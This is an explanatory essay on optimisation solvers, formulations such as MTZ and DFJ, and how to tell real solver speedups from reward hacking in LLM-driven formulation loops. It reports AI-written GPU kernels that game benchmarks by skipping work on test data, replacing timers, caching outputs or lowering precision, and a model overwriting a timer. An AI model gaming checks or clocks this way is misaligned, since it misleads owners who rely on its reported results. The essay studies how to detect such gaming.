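# Exploiting a solver's performance profile versus exploiting its errors or its measurement

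## Solvers, formulations and scores

A solver is a program that takes a mathematical problem, written as variables, constraints and an objective, and searches for the best values of the variables. Airlines, power companies and sports leagues use solvers to plan and schedule. Specialists wrote the inputs by hand for decades, but language models and automated search programs now write them too, and some of these systems are scored on how well the solver does with what they write. These systems will pick up anything about the solver that raises their score. They may learn what an expert knows, namely which ways of writing a problem suit the solver, but they may also learn to exploit a flaw in the answer check, a loose rounding tolerance or a timer that starts or stops at the wrong point. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what a solver does and where the score comes from.

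### Inside a mixed-integer solver

A golf course has to carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart takes four guests, a pull cart takes one, and golf carts may make up at most 60% of the fleet. Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, use this puzzle to show what a language model has to produce. With x golf carts and y pull carts, it becomes:

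```
minimise    x + y
subject to  4x + y ≥ 80
            y ≥ (2/3)x
            x, y ≥ 0 and whole
```

A mixed-integer program has a linear objective, linear constraints and at least some variables that must be whole numbers.

The whole-number requirement causes most of the difficulty. Dropping it leaves an ordinary linear program, called the linear relaxation, which is usually much easier to solve. For the carts, the relaxation's optimum is about 17.14 golf carts and 11.43 pull carts, or 28.57 in total. Nobody can buy a fraction of a cart, but the total is a lower bound on the size of any real fleet, because the relaxation allows every fleet that the original problem allows.

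Branch and bound uses such bounds to prove that a solution is optimal. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the maker of a widely used commercial solver, describes the procedure. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem into two branches that exclude that value. In this example, one branch requires x ≤ 17 and the other x ≥ 18. The relaxation of the first gives 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts. Both are whole numbers, so this solution, with a total of 29, becomes the incumbent, the best found so far. The relaxation of the second gives 30. No solution in that branch can beat 29, so the solver discards it without splitting it further.

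Solving the golf course's problem takes three relaxations. On harder problems, most branches also give fractional solutions and have to be split further, so the tree can grow to millions of nodes. As it searches, the solver tracks the incumbent's value and the best bound, which is the lowest relaxation value among the open nodes. The difference between the two is the optimality gap, and a gap of zero proves that the incumbent is optimal.

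Presolve and cutting planes also keep the tree small. Presolve rewrites the problem before the search starts. In one of Gurobi's examples, two non-negative whole numbers must satisfy 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1, so both must be zero, and presolve deletes them along with the constraint. Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. Suppose three yes-or-no items weigh 7, 4 and 5 against a limit of 15. The relaxation allows nine-tenths of each, for a weight of 14.4. But the three whole items weigh 16, so at most two can be chosen. The solver can add that limit as a constraint, which rules out the fractional solution because it selects 2.7 items in total. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an open solver with much the same core: a search tree with cuts, a linear program as the default relaxation, and presolve as a plug-in.

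The time a solver needs has little to do with the size of the problem. *Combinatorial Algorithms Used Inside a MIP Solver* (Achterberg, 2022) reports results on 7,030 real-world mixed-integer programs for the solver Achterberg works on at Gurobi. One of the largest had about 3.4 million yes-or-no variables, and presolve alone solved it in 69.8 seconds. Another had only 56 variables, and the solver had not closed the optimality gap after 10,000 seconds and 140 million nodes.

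Constraint programming, a second family of methods, gives each variable a finite domain of permitted values and states which combinations are allowed. The solver alternates between trying out values and propagation, which deletes values that the constraints rule out, until it finds a solution or proves that none exists. Suppose three variables must all differ, where two of them can be 1 or 2 and the third can be 1, 2 or 3. Three separate "not equal" constraints delete nothing, because every value is still possible when each pair is considered alone. A single AllDifferent constraint has its own propagation algorithm, which can detect that the first two variables use up 1 and 2 and immediately fix the third at 3. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) makes the same point about scheduling with CP-SAT,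 the constraint solver in Google's OR-Tools, where dedicated constraints such as NoOverlap prune more than the equivalent pairwise ones.

### Two ways to write the travelling salesman problem

A formulation is one way of writing a problem as variables, constraints and an objective. The AllDifferent example contains two formulations of one problem. In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) distinguish a formulation from an instance, which is the particular data that fill it in. In the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities, an instance is a list of cities and the distances between them.

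Both standard formulations have a yes-or-no variable xᵢⱼ for each ordered pair of cities, equal to 1 if the route goes straight from i to j. Both require exactly one arrival and one departure per city. That is not enough, because two separate loops of three cities each also meet the requirement. The formulations part ways over how to forbid such loops. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (DFJ, 1954) wrote one constraint for every group Q of cities that leaves out city 1:

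```
sum of xᵢⱼ over all i, j in Q  ≤  |Q| − 1
```

Here |Q| is the number of cities in the group. A closed loop through three cities needs three steps, and the constraint allows two. Miller, Tucker and Zemlin (MTZ, 1960) instead gave each city a position number u and wrote, for each ordered pair of cities other than city 1:

```
uᵢ − uⱼ + n·xᵢⱼ  ≤  n − 1
```

If the route goes from i to j, xᵢⱼ is 1 and the constraint reduces to uⱼ ≥ uᵢ + 1. The position number must rise at every step, so no loop can close except through city 1, which is exempt. As long as the x variables are whole numbers, the two formulations permit the same tours. For 50 cities, MTZ needs 2,352 of these constraints, while DFJ needs about 563 trillion of its own.

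DFJ is nevertheless the faster of the two, as *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) points out in arguing that size is not everything. The reason lies in the relaxation. A short proof by Velednitsky (2018), in *Short Combinatorial Proof that the DFJ Polytope is contained in the MTZ*, establishes that MTZ admits every fractional solution that DFJ admits. The converse fails, and a little algebra gives a sense of how badly. Add up the MTZ constraints around a loop of |Q| cities that avoids city 1. Each u appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel, and what remains is:

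```
sum of xᵢⱼ around the loop  ≤  |Q|(n − 1)/n
```

For a loop of three cities out of six, MTZ caps the sum at 2.5, while DFJ caps it at 2. With a thousand cities, the MTZ cap on the same loop is 2.997, which is barely a restriction.

The effect on the bound can be large. For example, six cities might lie in two clusters of three, with cities 1 km apart within a cluster and 100 km apart between clusters. The best tour crosses between the clusters twice and is 204 km long. The MTZ relaxation can set every xᵢⱼ within a cluster to one half and all the others to zero. Each city then has one arrival and one departure in total, equal position numbers satisfy every MTZ constraint (3 ≤ 5), and the total distance is 6 km. DFJ forbids this solution because the cluster without city 1 would contain three units of travel, and the limit is two. Its relaxation must send one unit out of that cluster and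 one back in, which gives a bound of 204 km, the length of the best tour.

A solver using the DFJ formulation therefore starts with a bound that needs no improvement. With MTZ, it starts at 6 km and has to raise the bound by the other 198 km through branching and its own cuts. This takes negligible time for six cities, but the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. *Compact Formulations of the Steiner Traveling Salesman Problem and Related Problems* (2012) credits Padberg and Sung with the general result that the MTZ bound is "extremely weak".

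The 563 trillion constraints are manageable because, as Robbins and colleagues note, a solver can generate them as it goes. It starts with few or none, looks for a group of cities that violates one in the current solution, adds that constraint and solves again. MTZ constraints are still popular for small instances, according to Velednitsky. Which formulation is better depends on the solver and the instances as well as the mathematics.

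### The loop that produces a score

Experts have traditionally chosen among formulations, but several research groups now use an automated loop instead. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one for constraint programs. The loop starts from a baseline formulation that is correct but may be slow. A language model receives the baseline, its running times and, in most versions, a selection of earlier attempts, and writes a new formulation. CP-SAT solves the new formulation on a set of training instances. For each answer, a checking program fixes the baseline's variables to the answer's values and accepts the answer if the baseline still has a solution. The checking program also records the solving time. If all of a formulation's answers pass and its total time is shorter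 than that of every earlier valid attempt, it joins a shortlist. At the end, the loop tests the shortlist on separate validation instances and returns the fastest formulation that still gives valid answers.

The language model is the generator, which writes the inputs. The harness is the code that runs the solver, checks the answer, measures the cost and reports the score. The solver never changes. The generator's information about its own success comes only from the harness, so it has no other source to check against if the harness is wrong.

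This loop uses the score only to select attempts. The language model's weights don't change, and the good attempts are kept in the shortlist and included in later prompts. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar selection on mixed-integer programs, where equivalent formulations can differ in running time by orders of magnitude. The score can also be used to train the generator. Guan and colleagues have a model write several programs for the same problem, run each in an isolated environment, compare the scores within the group, and adjust the model's weights so that programs like the better ones become more likely. They call this cycle "generate-execute-feedback-update". Unlike selection, which only yields a good formulation, training also changes what the model writes for problems the harness never scored.

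### Paying for right answers and paying for speed

What the generator learns depends on what the score rewards. In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to turn word problems into solver code. The model earned 0.5 points for output in the required format, 1 for code that ran, and 2 for an objective value within 0.01 of the known optimum. A second stage of training added 1 point if the answer was right and the model used an "advanced" technique, which the harness detected from a file listing the variables and constraints. These techniques included binary variables, nonlinear terms and Big-M constraints, in which a large constant, such as the n in the MTZ constraint, lets a yes-or-no variable switch a constraint on and off.

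This reward does not depend on running time. On a small instance, MTZ and DFJ would both receive the full 4.5 points, however long the solver took on either.

Even so, one point for technique changed what the model was good at. When trained on the second-stage reward alone, it solved 31.1% of OptMATH, the hardest benchmark, compared with 29.0% for the two-stage version, but only 92.2% of the easy NL4OPT problems, compared with 96.3%. Guan and colleagues use a simpler reward that gives one point for an answer correct to within 0.0001, a smaller amount for format, and again nothing for speed.

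Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, do count speed. Their reward has a term for format, a term for the outcome, and a third term for efficiency:

```
efficiency reward  =  1 − tanh(M / α)
```

M measures the solver's effort, such as solving time or number of iterations, and α is a scaling constant. Less effort brings the term closer to 1. The harness awards it only when the answer matches the known one, so a wrong answer gets no credit for speed. On seven problems enlarged up to eight times their original size, the resulting formulations solved faster than those of the Solver-Informed RL model, and at the largest size they had fewer constraints (100.6 on average against 117.2). The two models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. When only the efficiency term was removed,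 average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 80.3% to 77.4%. Rewarding speed therefore seems to have helped the model get answers right as well, though the effect on speed was not reported for this test.

Adding a speed term to the reward also changes what can go wrong. Timing errors don't affect a reward that counts only correct answers, but they can distort one that also counts speed. The answer check matters more too, because a formulation that omits a hard constraint may solve very fast, and if its answer passes, the harness will reward it for both correctness and speed.

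Much of what people want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a helpful reply, has no known optimum. Developers often score such outputs with a learned grader, which is a model trained to score them. A reward model is a learned grader trained on preference data, which records which outputs people preferred to others. The harness around a solver has an answer check and a clock that an engineer can inspect or replace, whereas a learned grader takes in an output and returns a number without a separate check or clock. Chen and colleagues give the risk of reward hacking, roughly a higher score that does not serve the score's purpose, as one reason to prefer a solver's result where one is available.

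The generator also receives the solver's result as a score. Suppose a generator in a loop that rewards speed replaces MTZ constraints with DFJ ones, and the score rises because the solver has less work to do. The score would also rise if the generator found a wrong formulation whose answer happened to fall within the 0.01 tolerance, or a program that stopped the timer early. The harness would report an improvement in each case, whether or not it was one the loop's owner wanted.

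## The distinction and the premises it rests on

Most people would call the switch to DFJ constraints a real improvement, and would call the lucky wrong answer and the stopped timer reward hacking. But researchers define reward hacking in several ways, and at least one definition can exclude both.

### Definitions of reward hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions: the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the training process or search actually maximises. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward it earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies:

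```
J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)   and   J_true(π) > J_true(π′)
```

Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

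Few proxies meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A clock that ranks every formulation correctly can still fail. Suppose three correct formulations take 100, 50 and 40 seconds, but the clock measures 100, 80 and 40, and the score is 100 minus the time in seconds. A generator that always writes the middle formulation has a true score of 50 and a measured score of 20. A generator that picks the slowest or the fastest with equal probability averages 30 on both scores, so its measured score is higher than the first generator's even though its true score is lower.

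Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for finite lists of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a condition, needed for the proof, that excludes some degenerate cases. It also extended the definition of hackability to flawed models of an environment. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. The definition describes a pair of scores, so the owner of a harness cannot use it to decide whether a particular formulation is a hack.

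Other definitions are based on outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward, and define hacking as the case where the policy that does best on the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the term to any single action whose proxy reward is far above its true reward. A harness owner with some way to find the true score could apply this second definition to a single formulation.

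Specification gaming is a closely related but looser idea. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block over. They contrast this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, and which surprised experts and proved pivotal. Both were unexpected ways to score highly, and Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and see no objective way to distinguish the good ones from the bad. They add that even the Lego flip is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm pursues a given objective.

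The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two phenomena that share the name. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training teaches a model a high-scoring behaviour that its developers did not want. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task it has been given, for instance by overwriting the tests, whether or not training rewarded cheating. Both could happen when a model is used with a solver. Guan and colleagues adjust a model's weights, so a flaw in their harness could lead to misspecified-reward exploitation. In Michailidis and colleagues' loop, the weights stay fixed and the model sees running times in its prompt, so a formulation written to get a falsely short running time would be task gaming.

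The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for cases that involve training. Here the term has a broader meaning: raising the reported score in ways that do not serve what the score was meant to measure. This usage is more practical for a solver because a false score misleads the owner just as much whether or not training is involved.

### Splitting the reported score

With a solver, one can write down what the score was meant to measure. For a single problem, let:

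```
V = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0
v = 1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0
t = the true solving time
u = the reported solving time
B = the time the baseline formulation takes

reported score   R  = v(B − u)
true score       R* = V(B − t)
```

Adding and subtracting v(B − t) splits the difference between the two scores into two parts:

```
R − R*  =  v(B − u) − v(B − t)  +  v(B − t) − V(B − t)
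        =  v(t − u)  +  (v − V)(B − t)
```

The first part, v(t − u), is measurement error, the time that the solver spent but the clock did not record. The second part, (v − V)(B − t), is correctness error, the credit that a wrong answer gets by passing the check. The proposed distinction is that gains in R* are intended and gains in either error term are reward hacking.

Four candidates show how this works with a baseline of 100 seconds:

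| Candidate | R | R* | Measurement error | Correctness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 40 s | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong in 10 s, but passes | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Right in 95 s, reported as 20 s | 80 | 5 | 75 | 0 |
| Right in 30 s, thanks to a harmless solver bug | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

A loop that keeps the highest reported score would choose the wrong answer, with the mistimed one second, even though these two have the lowest true scores. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers this reversal, but Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not if the reference is the baseline formulation. The wrong answer and the baseline both have a true score of 0, so by that measure the owner is no worse off.

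The distinction applies to gains rather than to whole formulations. If a correct formulation takes 40 seconds and the clock reads 30, its score of 70 consists of 60 real points and 10 false ones. The distinction also does not depend on intent, so a generator that drops a constraint by mistake gets the same correctness error as one that drops it knowingly. The error can also be negative. A check that rejects a right answer lowers the generator's score and may steer it away from a good formulation.

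When an answer is both wrong and mistimed, the division of its false score between the two errors is partly a convention. Suppose a wrong answer takes 60 seconds, passes the check and gets a reported time of 10. The formula attributes 50 points of its false score of 90 to measurement and 40 to correctness. One could equally attribute all 90 to correctness, since with a reliable check the answer would have scored zero whatever its reported time.

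No published work seems to state this distinction in full, but several works state parts of it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) studies people who adapt to a scoring rule. It counts a change as improvement if the change raises the quantity the rule is meant to predict, and as gaming if the change raises only the prediction.

The closest match comes from work on GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, a language model writes kernels that should run faster than PyTorch, the standard software. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accepts kernels that exploit the dimensions of the test data and rejects those that exploit its values. One kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a loop of exactly 64 steps because the data had 64 channels. The fixed length let the compiler optimise the loop, and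 the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Another kernel had to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the test inputs contained no negative numbers, the kernel returned any input of the test's size unchanged. It gives wrong answers on negative inputs, but its reported speedup was 374 times.

Both kinds of error are common in this field. The harness of *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another GPU benchmark, rejected 589 submissions as exploits, 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, in 259 kernels, was computing at a lower precision than the task required, which is a correctness error. Another 134 kernels replaced the timing functions and 100 moved work to where the timer did not record it, which are measurement errors.

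### The harmless bug

The fourth candidate is the hardest to classify. Suppose the solver's presolve has a bug that deletes a necessary constraint when it is written in a certain form, and the generator happens to produce that form. On the owner's problems, the best solution satisfies the deleted constraint anyway, so the solver still gets the right answer, in 30 seconds. Both scores are 70, so the gain counts as intended under the formula.

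Krakovna and colleagues discuss a case that looks similar. A simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator. They trace the failure to the designer's false assumptions about the simulator's physics. The cases differ because the simulator stands in for the real world, where the trick would fail, whereas the solver's owner will run this same program, bug included, and will have right answers after 30 seconds.

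The bug may do harm on the next problem, which is a better reason for unease. If the deleted constraint matters on a share p of future problems, the average true score is 70(1 − p). Once p exceeds one in seven, this is less than the 60 points that the ordinary 40-second formulation scores. If each wrong answer also does the owner harm equivalent to losing 100 seconds, the threshold is about 6%. The owner may not be able to tell from the training problems alone whether p is above the threshold.

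The owner can easily guard against this bug by checking each answer against the original constraints. Deleting a constraint can only add solutions, so if the best solution without that constraint satisfies all the original constraints, that solution is also the best one for the original problem. A bug that wrongly removes solutions is more dangerous, because the solver could miss a better solution and return an answer that still satisfies every constraint.

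Zhang and colleagues found a kernel that raises the same question. It computed cumulative products, where each output is the product of all the inputs so far. Once the running product became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, the kernel stopped multiplying and left the remaining outputs at zero. It was 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch and passed all the tests, but Zhang and colleagues and the two language models they used as judges all classed it as a hack. That verdict seems harsh. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the shortcut fails only if an infinite or undefined value appears later in the row. An owner whose data contain no such values gets correct answers faster.

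The harmless bug should therefore count as intended on problems where the owner can confirm the answers. The owner would still want to know about it, since the solver's next update may remove the bug and the speed it provides.

### What the owner has to want

Using the true score assumes that the owner wants this solver to be fast on these problems. Some owners want a portable formulation instead, and speed on one solver does not reliably predict speed on another. On the largest travelling-salesman instances in Yuan and colleagues' main tests, the formulation they evolved for Gurobi took 3.9 seconds on average, against 8.3 for the best expert-written one. On COPT, another commercial solver, the same two formulations took 129.8 and 130.0 seconds, while one evolved on COPT took 47.9.

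An owner who wants portability should use a different time in the formula, such as the average over several solvers. If the harness still runs only Gurobi, the part of the gain that exists only on Gurobi becomes a measurement error. The line depends on the owner's purpose, as Krakovna and colleagues' remark about the Lego flip would suggest, but it is definite once the owner has stated that purpose in terms of right answers and time.

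Insight is harder to accommodate because a formula based on seconds cannot measure whether anyone has learned why a formulation is fast. A loop can still produce some insight as a by-product. Yuan and colleagues built a system that records lessons from its attempts, and each lesson consists of a condition, a strategy and an effect. When given lessons from other problems, a smaller language model came close to the larger model's results on a new problem.

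Zhang and colleagues had yet another purpose, to measure skill at writing kernels. In three of the KernelBench tasks, the correct output was zero for every possible input. GPT-5.5 recognised this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. The answers were right and the times were real, so neither error term is involved. Zhang and colleagues still excluded the tasks, because the speedups came from analysing the task and not from writing fast kernels. The same shortcut would have been ideal for an owner who only needed those outputs.

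Correctness must also have a definition that does not depend on the solver. Yuan and colleagues define their goal as finding the fastest correct formulation, but their harness can only test whether objective values match known optimal values on a set of instances. Known optima often come from solvers. If the same solver supplies both the reference value and the new answer, one bug could corrupt both, and the check would pass a wrong answer every time. This weakens the evidence for correctness but does not affect its definition. The shortest tour through 50 cities has a certain length whether or not any program has found it, and a second solver can help establish that length. The premise is harder to defend for learned graders, where there may be no standard of correctness apart from somebody's judgement.

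The premise about the clock is that it is there to measure the wait, and a low reading is not itself the goal. A planner whose schedule takes 95 seconds waits 95 seconds whatever the log shows, so the reading is useful only as a record of the wait. This is a reply to the objection that an owner who rewards low readings has asked for them. Commenters on another forum post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, disagreed about a model that overwrote a timer to return zeros. One thought this looked like hacking the reward itself, while another regarded the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera. The formula gives the same result on either view, because u is below t.

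It is less obvious which running time to measure. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes kernels that stored their outputs on the first run and returned them on later ones, with apparent speedups of more than 1,000 times. Those speedups were false, but reusing stored outputs can legitimately save time if the finished product will receive the same inputs again. The paper requires first-run and later-run times to be reported separately for any kernel that relies on stored outputs. The owner can then decide which time to use as t.

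The formula gives a wrong answer a true score of zero, which may be too high. A crew schedule that leaves a flight without a pilot is worse than no schedule. Subtracting a penalty for wrong answers from the true score widens the gap between the two scores, but it doesn't change how the distinction classifies wrong answers that pass. The penalty also fixes the odd result that a right answer taking 150 seconds has a true score of −50, lower than a wrong answer's zero. Scoring anything slower than the baseline as zero would help too, since the owner can always go back to the baseline.

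Zero may also be too low a value for an answer that is nearly right, since a delivery route 1% longer than the shortest is worth almost as much. An owner who would accept that route can define "right" as within 1% of the optimum, and a formulation that gets there sooner then deserves its score. A problem arises when the check applies a looser standard than the owner needs, as can happen with numerical tolerances.

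### The substitution test

An owner rarely sees the true score directly. The substitution test estimates it by replacing one component of the harness (the checker, the clock or the arithmetic) with a more trustworthy one and scoring the same output again. For example, the owner might replace rounded decimals with exact fractions. If the gain disappears, it depended on a flaw in the replaced component.

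In the table, a reliable checker lowers the score of the wrong answer from 90 to 0, and a reliable clock lowers the score of the mistimed one from 80 to 5. Neither change affects the ordinary 40-second formulation, which scores 60, or the one with the harmless bug, which scores 70.

Zhang and colleagues did much the same with KernelBench, without having any kernels rewritten. They replaced the checker with one that also multiplies the test inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. On tasks with a single operation, this lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. Separately, they let PyTorch use the fast matrix hardware of modern graphics processors. On tasks that chain several operations, this change alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the stricter checker lowered it only to 0.85. Over all tasks, the two changes together lowered the average from 1.43 to 0.88, which means GPT-5.5's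 kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

The change to PyTorch affects the baseline B, which the formula takes as given. If the harness uses a baseline time b that is slower than the owner would really get, the gap between the two scores has a third term, v(b − B). This term makes the generator's achievement look larger than it is, but it is the same for every passing answer to a given problem, so it gives the generator no reason to prefer one passing formulation to another.

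How far a surviving gain can be trusted depends on the substitute. After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch, but an audit found four that Zhang and colleagues considered hacks, including the one for cumulative products. Two language models did the initial screening, and people reviewed the six kernels that both had flagged.

An owner can also replace the solver, but would need to interpret the result differently. The formulation with the harmless bug might lose its advantage on a corrected solver, much as the Gurobi formulation did on COPT. If the owner means to keep the present solver, that loss does not make the gain false, but it suggests that the gain may not outlast the next update.

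## Fitting inputs to a solver's real strengths and weaknesses

A gain that remains under a better checker and a better clock comes from how the solver really behaves on the input. Here, a solver's performance profile means how its true cost, such as running time, varies from input to input when its answers are right. In the notation of the true score, this profile is t as a function of the input, with V equal to 1. A generator can change the input by rewriting the formulation or, in some research, by changing the instance.

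### Other uses of the term

Optimisation researchers already use "performance profile" for a way of comparing solvers. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed it for results over a set of test problems. For each problem, they divide a solver's time by the best time that any solver achieved. The profile is a curve that gives, for each threshold τ, the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ:

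```
r(p, s)  =  time of solver s on problem p / best time of any solver on p
ρ(s, τ)  =  share of problems with r(p, s) ≤ τ
```

The left end of the curve shows the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and the right end shows the share it solved at all. According to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026), these curves are still among the most widely used tools for comparing continuous optimisation methods.

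A generator could learn little from these curves, because they do not show which problems suit which solver. Suppose solver A takes 10, 20 and 30 seconds on three problems, and solver B takes 5, 40 and 30. Each has the best time on two problems and takes twice the best time on the other. Their curves are therefore identical, although B is the better choice for the first problem and A for the second. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) points out that the curves also leave out progress on problems that a solver fails to finish.

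The term "performance profile" has another meaning in research on anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and give better answers the longer they run. There it means answer quality as a function of computing time, as *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) explains. *Observation Subset Selection as Local Compilation of Performance Profiles* (2012) describes a conditional version that also depends on the quality of the inputs. This is closer to the meaning used here, but input quality there means accuracy, and two equally exact formulations of the same problem can take very different times to solve. Dolan and Moré mention an older use that is closer still, a plot of some performance measure against a property of the problem.

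### What makes an input suit a solver

DFJ constraints help a solver because they tighten the relaxation, but a tighter relaxation often comes from a larger formulation. In the facility location problem, a company chooses which warehouses to open and how much each ships to each customer. The usual formulation links shipments to the opening decision with one capacity constraint per warehouse. A tighter one has a linking constraint for every pair of warehouse and customer. On the largest instances Yuan and colleagues tested, with 300 warehouses and 600 customers, the tighter formulation has 180,000 linking constraints. Gurobi took 113.4 seconds on average with the tighter formulation and 87.3 with the looser one.

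Symmetry can slow a solver more than a loose relaxation does. The bin packing problem is to fit items of known weights into as few bins as possible. The textbook formulation numbers the bins and has a yes-or-no variable for each item and bin. Swapping the contents of two bins changes the variables but not the packing, so a packing with ten bins has about 3.6 million equivalent versions. Unless the solver detects the symmetry, it may examine many of these versions separately. Another formulation treats each bin as a path from empty to full and counts how many items of each weight start at each load level, so the bins have no numbers. On 100 test instances with 200 items each, Gurobi solved all of them in this form, in 5.0 seconds on average, but solved only 28 with numbered bins within the ten-minute limit.

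In constraint programming, an extra constraint may let the solver delete more values, but the solver also has to spend time processing it. Michailidis and colleagues studied balanced incomplete block designs, in which every pair of objects must appear together in the same number of groups. In 79% of its attempts, their language model tried to remove symmetry by ordering the columns of a table, a standard technique. Some of these tables had 8 rows and 2,744 columns, and Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the added propagation took as much time as it saved in search. Only 19 of 3,000 attempts at this problem finished the training instances with valid answers.

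A formulation also interacts with the solver's own presolve, cuts and search rules. Yuan and colleagues warn that constraints once regarded as good practice can now interfere with these routines. Their tests on job-shop scheduling, which assigns start times to jobs that share machines, included a 2016 formulation that replaces the usual Big-M constraints with variables that track idle time. With Gurobi, it took about nine times as long as the older formulation on the largest instances (158.1 seconds against 17.7), but with SCIP it was faster (405.9 seconds against 491.3) and solved 39 instances instead of 27.

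A performance profile belongs to a particular solver, and perhaps to a particular version of it. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Benchmarking in Optimization* that a benchmark arguably tests only one implementation of an algorithm, with its own compiler settings and library versions.

### Evolving formulations for Gurobi

Yuan and colleagues' system, FormuEvo, starts from a description of the problem and a textbook formulation written as a program. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini in the main tests, writes a population of eight variants. Gurobi solves each variant on 100 small instances, with 30 cities each for the travelling salesman problem. If the code fails or an objective value differs from the known optimum, a repair model gets the error messages and one attempt to fix the formulation. The system discards any formulation that still fails.

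The harness ranks the remaining formulations by a shifted geometric mean of their running times, in seconds:

```
mean time  =  ((t₁ + 1) × (t₂ + 1) × … × (tₙ + 1))^(1/n)  −  1
```

This average is standard in solver benchmarking because it prevents a few slow instances from dominating the result. Using it also assumes that the owner will accept a longer total time in some cases. A formulation that takes 9 seconds on each of two instances scores 9 by this average. One that takes 1 second and 31 seconds scores 7, so it ranks higher, although the owner would wait 32 seconds in total instead of 18. Michailidis and colleagues add up the times instead, so their loop would choose the first formulation.

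Running time shows that a formulation is slow but not why, so FormuEvo also collects statistics from Gurobi. These include the numbers of variables, constraints and search-tree nodes, the gap between the first relaxation and the optimum, and how much presolve removed. In their prompts, Yuan and colleagues call this list a "solver performance profile", a narrower use of the term than the one here. A diagnostic model reads the statistics, the code and usually some lessons from earlier attempts. It identifies the main bottleneck, such as a weak relaxation or excessive branching, recommends up to three changes and notes what to preserve.

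The generator then uses this advice to revise one formulation or combine two. The eight fastest formulations, old or new, survive into the next generation. Five generations produce 48 formulations and cost about $2 for the travelling salesman problem.

The system's success depended partly on the diagnosis of how this solver was spending its time. Without it, the best travelling-salesman formulation took 6.5 seconds on the largest instances instead of 3.9. On job-shop scheduling, the time rose from 15.4 seconds to 18.0, slightly worse than the best expert formulation.

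The winning travelling-salesman formulation combines the flow formulation, the best expert-written one in the test, with some of the constraints from another expert formulation, DFJ. In the flow formulation, city 1 sends out one unit of an imaginary commodity for every other city, and each of those cities keeps one unit. A loop that avoids city 1 would receive nothing, so it cannot occur. FormuEvo added DFJ constraints only for pairs of cities, groups of three that include city 1, and selected groups of three or four neighbouring cities. For 100 cities, this comes to fewer than 11,000 constraints, compared with about 6 × 10²⁹ for the full DFJ formulation. In the earlier example with two clusters of three cities, one of the added constraints covers the cluster without city 1, so the bound would start at the full 204 km.

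The evolved formulation still beat the flow formulation at 100 cities, although the search had used only 30-city instances. The expert formulation with the tightest known relaxation had solved 30 cities in 3.3 seconds, but its size grew so quickly that at 100 cities it solved none of the 100 instances within ten minutes. A generator that relied on theory alone might well have chosen it for its tight relaxation.

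FormuEvo's advantage varied widely on the largest instances of the seven problems. The competing formulations include some from EvoCut, an earlier system that uses a language model to add constraints to an existing formulation.

| Problem | Best competing formulation (s) | FormuEvo (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 8.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
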